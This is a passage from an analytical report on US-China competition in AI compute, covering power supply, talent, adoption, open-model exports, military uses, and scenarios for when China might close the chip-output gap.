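China has enough electricity to make up for this inefficiency, and could power far more chips than it can make or buy. A copy of Colossus 2 built with Horinger's current chips would need 2.3 gigawatts instead of 0.95. The extra 1.4 gigawatts is about 0.25% of the capacity that China added in 2025. Even if Huawei could match Nvidia's entire 2026 output with 950DTs, the chips would draw about 83 gigawatts, a fifth of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects China to have.

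Electricity would narrow the gap only if American companies bought chips they could not power. CSIS argues that this was already happening to the large cloud companies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027, but they expect on-site generation to fill most of the shortfall. Epoch AI argues in *AI energy use* that power is less of a bottleneck for the United States than most people think. Orders for on-site equipment support that view, although local opposition or slow deliveries could still hold projects back.

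### Talent

Talented engineers help explain how Chinese companies build such good models with so few chips. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came from Tsinghua University. Competitive models have also come from Meituan, a food delivery company, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and more than a hundred other products. This variety suggests that the skills are widespread. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the dozens of capable Chinese developers with an American frontier that is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

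China has so many developers that it doesn't depend on any one company's success, and different companies can lead in different fields. ByteDance, for example, makes one of the best video generators. But these companies also split China's smaller supply of chips, and many repeat the same experiments. The American supply is larger and more concentrated, so a leading American company can attempt training runs that no Chinese company could.

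Skilled researchers would matter less if AI systems, which themselves need chips, took over much of the research. For now, the Chinese government is trying to keep its talent at home. JPMorganChase reports that the government has increased its scrutiny of innovative companies that want to move abroad to raise American money.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, argues that analysts focus too much on which country invents a technology first. In *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce new inventions, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. A general-purpose technology such as electricity raises productivity in many industries, but each industry first has to reorganise its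 work around the technology. The country that does this fastest can grow faster than its rivals for decades. In testimony to a US congressional commission (*Jeffrey Ding Testimony*, 2023), Ding calls this mechanism central to the rise and fall of great powers.

A head start in a technology may count for little if another country adopts it faster. Suppose country A gets a technology one year before country B, but takes 30 years to adopt it fully, while B takes 20. If adoption rises steadily in both, B catches up three years after A gets the technology, when each has reached 10%. After 15 years, A is at 50% and B at 70%. The American lead in model capability is less than a year, so modestly faster adoption in China could outweigh it.

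Ding's theory doesn't imply that China will win, however. In an interview published by Lawfare, he said that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume. JPMorganChase, by contrast, considers diffusion a likely Chinese advantage because of the government's push for adoption and China's cheap, open models. Ding published his assessment before most of that push. But pushing adoption doesn't guarantee that companies will use AI productively, and the shortage of inference capacity limits how many can use it heavily.

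In a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding applied the argument to export controls. He questioned the assumption that advanced AI will change national power by about 2028. If the effects take ten years or more, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies, a short American lead is worth less and the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more, including the risk that they speed up China's development of its own chips.

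The main objection is that some capabilities matter before they spread. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws that human experts had missed. A government that wants to use such a model for hacking needs only one team with access to it and doesn't have to reorganise its economy. JPMorganChase warns that a sudden advance could widen the gap between countries "overnight". Defence takes much longer, because every hospital, bank and power company has to install the repairs. Ding allows for cases like this in his testimony, where he says his argument has less bearing on other ways countries use technology for influence.

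Such an advantage may not last. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks about four months after the American model came out. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether being first would give any country a decisive advantage, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Still, four months is long enough to break into many networks or to repair many flaws in one's own, so Ding's argument is more persuasive for economic growth over a decade or two than for hacking.

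### Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers have many more foreign users than one would expect from their supply of chips. Worldwide downloads of Chinese models caught up with those of American models in 2025, according to JPMorganChase. Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year of their launch. In the week to 15 November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens there, more than any other model.

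That is less computing than it sounds. The model uses 8 billion active parameters for reading and 16 billion for writing, so it needed 0.9 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the week's traffic, excluding attention. About 8,000 to 16,000 H100s could handle that at a tenth of their peak speed. OpenAI was using more than 100 times as many at the end of 2025. Most customers of the large American developers don't need to go through OpenRouter, so its rankings are a poor guide to total use.

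Most foreign customers of Chinese AI models don't run them on China's chips. Liao explains in *China's Token Exports Are Exploding* that only a minority connect directly to Chinese developers' own services, while the rest run the models through international cloud platforms or on private clusters. China's chip shortage therefore does little to limit the spread of its open-weight models, some of which run on chips that Nvidia can't sell to China.

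The developers earn less from this kind of use because a customer who downloads a free model may pay them nothing. The new commercial licences are one attempt to change that. MiniMax already depends on foreign customers, earning 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai, according to Epoch AI.

JPMorganChase argues that foreign adoption also gives China data, feedback and influence over technical standards. The claim about data is doubtful for models that customers run themselves, since those customers don't have to send anything back to the developer. Influence over standards is more plausible, because programmers who build products around a Chinese model may stay with its successors, and China already exports cloud services and telecommunications networks to parts of Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.

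### Military uses

Many military uses of AI need little compute. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, uses image recognition to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to process intelligence. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 26 gigabytes, so it would fit on a single H100. A drone that must work without a radio link can use only the small chips it carries.

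The American military also wants the most capable models. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Training such models takes enormous clusters of chips, but an army can use a model that a company has already trained. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, which the Chinese army could surely obtain. In a crisis, the Chinese government could also take computing capacity from commercial users.

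Compute would matter more in a long cyber campaign, with thousands of agents searching for flaws at once, or in the constant analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages. The side with more chips could search more targets, and the side with the better model would find flaws that the other missed.

International rules do little to restrain either country. Both attended a summit on military AI in February 2026, but neither signed its 20 principles. In 2024 their leaders did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a new government dialogue on AI.

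## What would it take for China to close the compute gap in the early 2030s?

To match Nvidia's output of computing power by 2031, Huawei would have to almost quadruple its own output every year, even if Nvidia's only doubled each year. Huawei's output is growing much more slowly, and the main technical advances that could speed it up are unlikely to arrive before about 2030. The gap could narrow sooner if a war over Taiwan or a fall in investment caused American supply to collapse.

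### The catch-up formula

Suppose the United States produces r times as much compute a year as China. If Chinese output grows by a factor of g_C each year and American output by a factor of g_A, the ratio shrinks by a factor of g_C ÷ g_A each year. It reaches one after:

years = ln(r) ÷ (ln(g_C) − ln(g_A))

Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. If Chinese output triples each year and American output doubles, China would reach parity in about eight years (ln 25 ÷ ln 1.5), around 2034. To get there in five years, Chinese output would have to grow 3.8-fold a year (2 × 25^(1/5)).

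The table gives the years to parity from a 25-fold gap.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output | American output grows 1.5-fold | American output doubles | American output grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11 | Never | Never |
| 3-fold | 4.6 | 7.9 | 18 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

The growth rates matter more than the starting point. Counting every Chinese and American chip designer reduces the gap to about 13-fold, but even if Chinese output tripled each year while American output doubled, China would still need more than six years to catch up. At those rates, a one-off doubling of Chinese output, for example from a better manufacturing process, would bring parity forward by only 1.7 years.

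The gap is widening. Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but many of the new ones are slower than the 910C, so its output of computing power is growing only about 1.6-fold, while worldwide sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to grow much more slowly still, from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, or about 17% a year, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Output can grow faster than spending because each year's equipment adds to what the factories already have, and because yields improve. But it is hard to see how this budget could support fourfold growth every year.

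### Output, stock and old chips

Parity in stock comes later than parity in output because the leader still has all the chips it made while it was ahead. If output has been growing by a factor of g for many years, the total stock is:

stock = yearly output × g ÷ (g − 1)

If American output doubles every year and Chinese output triples, the American stock of compute equals two years' output at the current rate, and the Chinese stock equals one and a half. When China's output matched America's, its stock would therefore be three-quarters as large, and would need another eight or nine months to catch up.

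If growth had been slower, at 25% a year for American output and 90% for Chinese output, China would need about two years longer to catch up.

The US has about seven times as much computing power in stock as China, and the gap would be wider without China's foreign chips. Unless China imports many more, that ratio will rise towards the larger ratio in chip output before it can start to fall.

Chips also lose value as they age, which helps a country that is catching up because more of the leader's stock is old. If every chip lost 30% of its value each year, the eight or nine months in the first example would fall to about five.

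How fast chips lose value depends on the supply of electricity. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI. A data centre that cannot get more power therefore gives up about four-fifths of its potential output by keeping its Blackwell chips, but one with spare power has little reason to scrap them. A Blackwell B300 uses about two kilowatts, which costs 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, so the rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity bill. China has more spare electricity than the United States, so it can run old chips for longer.

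### Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030

Epoch AI has roughly estimated how much Huawei could produce in 2030 if China's memory industry did very well. The estimate assumes that by the end of that year Chinese factories can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make roughly 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, whereas Nvidia should be making about 100 million as early as 2028.

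For Huawei, this means growing between 1.9-fold and 2.1-fold a year from its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia is expected to grow from 23 million to 100 million in two years, which is also about 2.1-fold a year. Even in the optimistic scenario, Huawei would only match Nvidia's growth rate. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's in 2030. If it kept doubling each year, it would be 22 to 33 times as large.

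The scenario also requires chip production to accelerate sharply late in the decade. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028. Reaching 12–18 million would require output to grow 3.5 to 4.2 times in each of the following two years.

Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes only one chip in 2030, the Ascend 980, with 384 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 16 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Huawei has not published the chip's specifications. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as on the Ascend 950, each chip would equal about four H100s, which is roughly the average for the chips Nvidia is making in 2026. Huawei would need to make 3 million to 4.5 million Ascend 980s.

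Some of these assumptions could be too pessimistic about Huawei. In the scenario, chip speeds double with each generation, but Huawei has since raised its target for the 970. If the 980 were 1.75 times as fast as Epoch AI assumes and used the same amount of memory, Huawei's output would be 21–31 million H100-equivalents. Using less memory per chip would also raise output, as long as SMIC could supply the extra logic dies. But 2 million wafers a month is a high estimate. Some analysts expect 1.4 million, which would reduce the original range to about 8–13 million.

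### Forecasts of each country's share

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures each country's total compute by the power its AI data centres can use. It projects that the world total will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts in 2031. China's share would grow from 11% to about 15%, and the United States would have a little under 70%.

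Measuring compute in gigawatts overstates China's share because its chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11% of the power but only about 5% of the H100-equivalents. If China's chips remain as inefficient relative to everyone else's, a 15% share of the power in 2031 would provide about 7% of the computing. The United States would then have about 11 times as much computing as China.

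The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a similar figure for China. An earlier version from Europe 2031 gives the group's shares as 87% for the United States and 11% for China in 2026, and 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. The group's American share is higher because it credits nearly all Western compute to the United States.

Europe 2031 also forecasts slower growth everywhere. World capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, but by 2031 the annual rate is expected to fall to 1.25-fold, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. About 700 should exist by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390–430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. This limit constrains TSMC but not SMIC, which has no EUV machines, so it could help China narrow the gap. Computing power will grow faster than these figures suggest, however,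 because each new generation of chips performs more computation per gigawatt.

Forecasts more favourable to China tend to extend a trend or measure something other than supply. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the gap in 16-bit speed between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Memory bandwidth had grown by 24% a year on Chinese chips and 13% on others, and they thought Chinese chips could reach parity in the next generation. By the catch-up formula, though, closing the 2.5-fold gap that then existed between Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C would take about ten years at those rates. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, also improved on the B200 by much more than 13%. It has 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 4 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so the gap has grown to 5.5-fold. Blablová and Rahman still expected China to stay behind for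 the rest of the decade unless export controls eroded.

In *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, the investment blogger itsericding predicts that China will account for more than half of the world's demand for AI compute by the end of the decade, up from 6% in 2025. He expects demand to grow by 150% a year in China and 60% in the United States. Huawei already cannot meet demand, so more orders would not produce more chips in the short run. Even if each country's supply grew as fast as he expects its demand to grow, closing a 25-fold gap in output would take about seven years.

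### China's official target

China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030. The table compares this target with earlier official figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the June 2025 figure in 16-bit operations, and the last column is based on the assumption that the other figures use the same measure.

| Date | Capacity (exaFLOPS) | Equivalent number of H100s |
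|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The figure for the end of 2025 is close to Epoch AI's estimates of about 1 million H100-equivalents owned by Chinese companies plus 660,000 smuggled. The match may be partly coincidental, because Epoch AI leaves out several Chinese chip designers.

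China's target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030 is surprisingly modest. Capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). At that pace, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 40% a year. Adding the remaining 7,600 exaFLOPS by then would require the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s a year, which is roughly what all Chinese chip designers together may already be producing.

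China may well exceed the target, as it has exceeded past forecasts. Tao reports that in 2025 the research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year and 2,782 by 2028. China exceeded the first figure by more than 50% and had nearly reached the second by mid-2026. But the increase over the past year equals about 1.4 million H100s, roughly twice what Huawei produced in that time. The rest must come from imported chips, other Chinese designers and changes in what officials count. A stricter export policy would cut off some of those imports.

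Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) puts the investment behind the target at 3.8 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, which Hart converts to $532 billion. This covers all information infrastructure, including phone networks, and is only slightly more than the 3.7 trillion yuan that the ministry's plan gives for the previous five years, so it is not a huge new state budget for AI chips. The plan does call for clusters of 100,000 chips or more and for greater efforts to make data centres work with Chinese chips. In June, 52 Chinese facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each.

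### A Chinese EUV machine

A working EUV machine would let SMIC print denser chips with fewer steps, so each wafer would yield more computing power. Doubling the density by itself would save China less than two years, but EUV would also let SMIC keep improving as TSMC does.

Low and colleagues estimate that China will make chips at large scale with domestic EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. They get the earlier dates by comparing China's prototype with ASML's early tools, and the later ones by adding the 23 years the industry took to develop EUV to the start of China's programme, which they place between 2015 and 2021. The bank UBS also considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade. Kwon Seok-joon, a South Korean engineering professor, is more optimistic and thinks a "Chinese ASML" could emerge within ten years, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML”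 by 2030* (2026). But a company could be called that years before its EUV machines made chips in volume.

Low and colleagues also consider why China might move faster than ASML did. Hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML, and people in the Chinese project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. AI could help engineers write control software and simulate experiments. But China has barely begun work on some of the materials it needs. Even for common types of DUV lithography, its companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals.

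Late arrival would limit the effect too. If China had ten EUV machines in 2031, other countries would have about 70 times as many.

Chinese immersion DUV machines could help sooner by allowing SMIC and the memory makers to build more factories. China plans to make about 20 in 2027, up from five in 2026, according to TrendForce, while its imports of DUV machines averaged 45 a year between 2021 and 2024. UBS expects high-volume production of the machines within two to five years. Low and colleagues expect large-scale 7 nm chip production with them between 2032 and 2038. Both forecasts could be right, because ASML and its customers needed years to get from a working machine to large-scale chip production.

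### Stacked chips at high yield

Stacking logic dies would let Huawei put more computing power beside each stack of scarce HBM. This suits China because memory limits Huawei's production, while SMIC has capacity to spare. A two-layer chip needs twice as much silicon, so stacking would not help if logic dies were the limit.

Whether stacking works depends on yield. At the defect rate in the Kirin example, only 12% of stacks made from two 400-square-millimetre dies would contain two good ones. Raising that to 50% would require SMIC to cut its defect rate to a third of that level, even if bonding caused no failures.

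Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on the logic die. Today's memory connects through the edges of the die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area, and therefore its computing power, but only doubles the length of its edges. Stacked memory could connect across the whole face of the die, so the connections would grow with its area. Epoch AI thinks this could raise memory bandwidth as well as speed, though the memory would have to withstand the heat of the logic beneath it.

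Huawei's first stacked AI chip is due around 2030, so stacking is unlikely to have a large effect on the company's output before 2031. Because Nvidia plans to stack denser dies sooner, Huawei's success is more likely to stop the gap in chip performance from growing than to close it.

### Looser or tighter export controls

The quickest way for China to get more compute is to buy it. If Nvidia sold a tenth of its 2028 output to China, Chinese buyers would receive about 10 million H100-equivalents, ten times what Huawei could make that year with Chinese memory. Including Huawei's 1 million, China would get about 11 million, and Nvidia's other customers would get about eight times as many. Allowing HBM sales to China would also add compute, but more slowly, because Huawei would still have to build the chips.

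China might not accept such an offer. Hart reports that licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and that Nvidia expected none in the next quarter. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying American chips, even when the sale is licensed. A change in American policy would therefore not have much effect unless Beijing changed its policy too.

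Tighter controls would help the United States, and several are already before Congress. The MATCH Act would try to stop China from importing ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion lithography machine that can make 7 nm chips and that some Chinese factories can still buy, according to Low and colleagues. Since China cannot yet replace these machines, losing access to them would slow new factories within a year or two, though existing factories would keep running. The effect would also depend on the Dutch government, and China would have an even stronger reason to finish its own machines.

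### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the American supply of new AI chips, because nearly all of them pass through factories there. Factories in mainland China could keep producing, so China's output could suddenly exceed the American supply.

Even if China began adding compute faster than the United States, it would not immediately have the larger stock. The world should have at least 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, counting only Nvidia's sales this year. Based on the shares in the customs estimate, about 31 million of these would be in the United States and 4 million in China. If American supply then stopped and Chinese output doubled every year from 1.8 million H100-equivalents, China would catch up in a little over three years. If Chinese output stayed at 1.8 million a year, catching up would take about 15 years.

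The second case may be more realistic. SMIC relies on foreign machines, parts and materials, and a war would probably cut off many of them. Capturing TSMC's factories would not solve this, because they need the same foreign suppliers and may not survive the fighting.

Production forecasts can't predict when a war might start, but the United States is becoming less exposed to one. TSMC plans to invest about $265 billion there, with at least ten chip factories and two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, according to Hart. That is more than four times the company's capital budget for 2026, so the work will take years. The packaging plants are especially important because without them, Arizona's logic dies would still need to go abroad to be made into AI chips.

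### An American investment slump

American output could also stop growing because companies no longer want to pay for it. If it stayed flat for two years while Chinese output tripled each year, a 25-fold gap would shrink to less than threefold. If American output then went back to doubling each year, China would reach parity after about four and a half years in total instead of eight.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but would then need AI to transform the economy to grow further. A slump in the late 2020s is therefore plausible if revenue disappoints.

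A slump would probably hurt Chinese developers too, because investors who pulled out of American AI companies might also pull out of Chinese ones. But China's chipmakers have more state support. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is an explicit goal, according to Low and colleagues. Chips and memory would also become cheaper for Chinese companies, where they could buy them legally or from smugglers. A slump would therefore help China catch up in relative terms, even if both countries ended up with less compute than without it.

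### New kinds of hardware

Chips made from two-dimensional materials, which are films as little as one atom thick, could make China's lack of EUV machines less important. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that a Chinese start-up plans to make 5 nm-class chips from these materials by 2029 without EUV. Transistors made from them could in principle stay efficient at sizes where silicon leaks current. But to make AI chips, a factory would have to grow nearly flawless films across whole wafers and connect billions of transistors, so a first product in 2029 would be a long way from competing with Nvidia.

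Other researchers are trying new ways to produce the light for lithography. A group at Tsinghua University wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and has reportedly received funding for a test site. In the United States, xLight is working on a different accelerator-based source, and Substrate is trying to print chips with X-rays. Low and colleagues advise heavy scepticism about all three projects, because producing the light is only one step towards a commercial machine.

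A breakthrough in chipmaking would help China most if its factories could use it with the equipment they already have. One that needed new precision machinery would favour the United States and its allies, whose toolmakers and chip factories have more experience bringing laboratory techniques into mass production.
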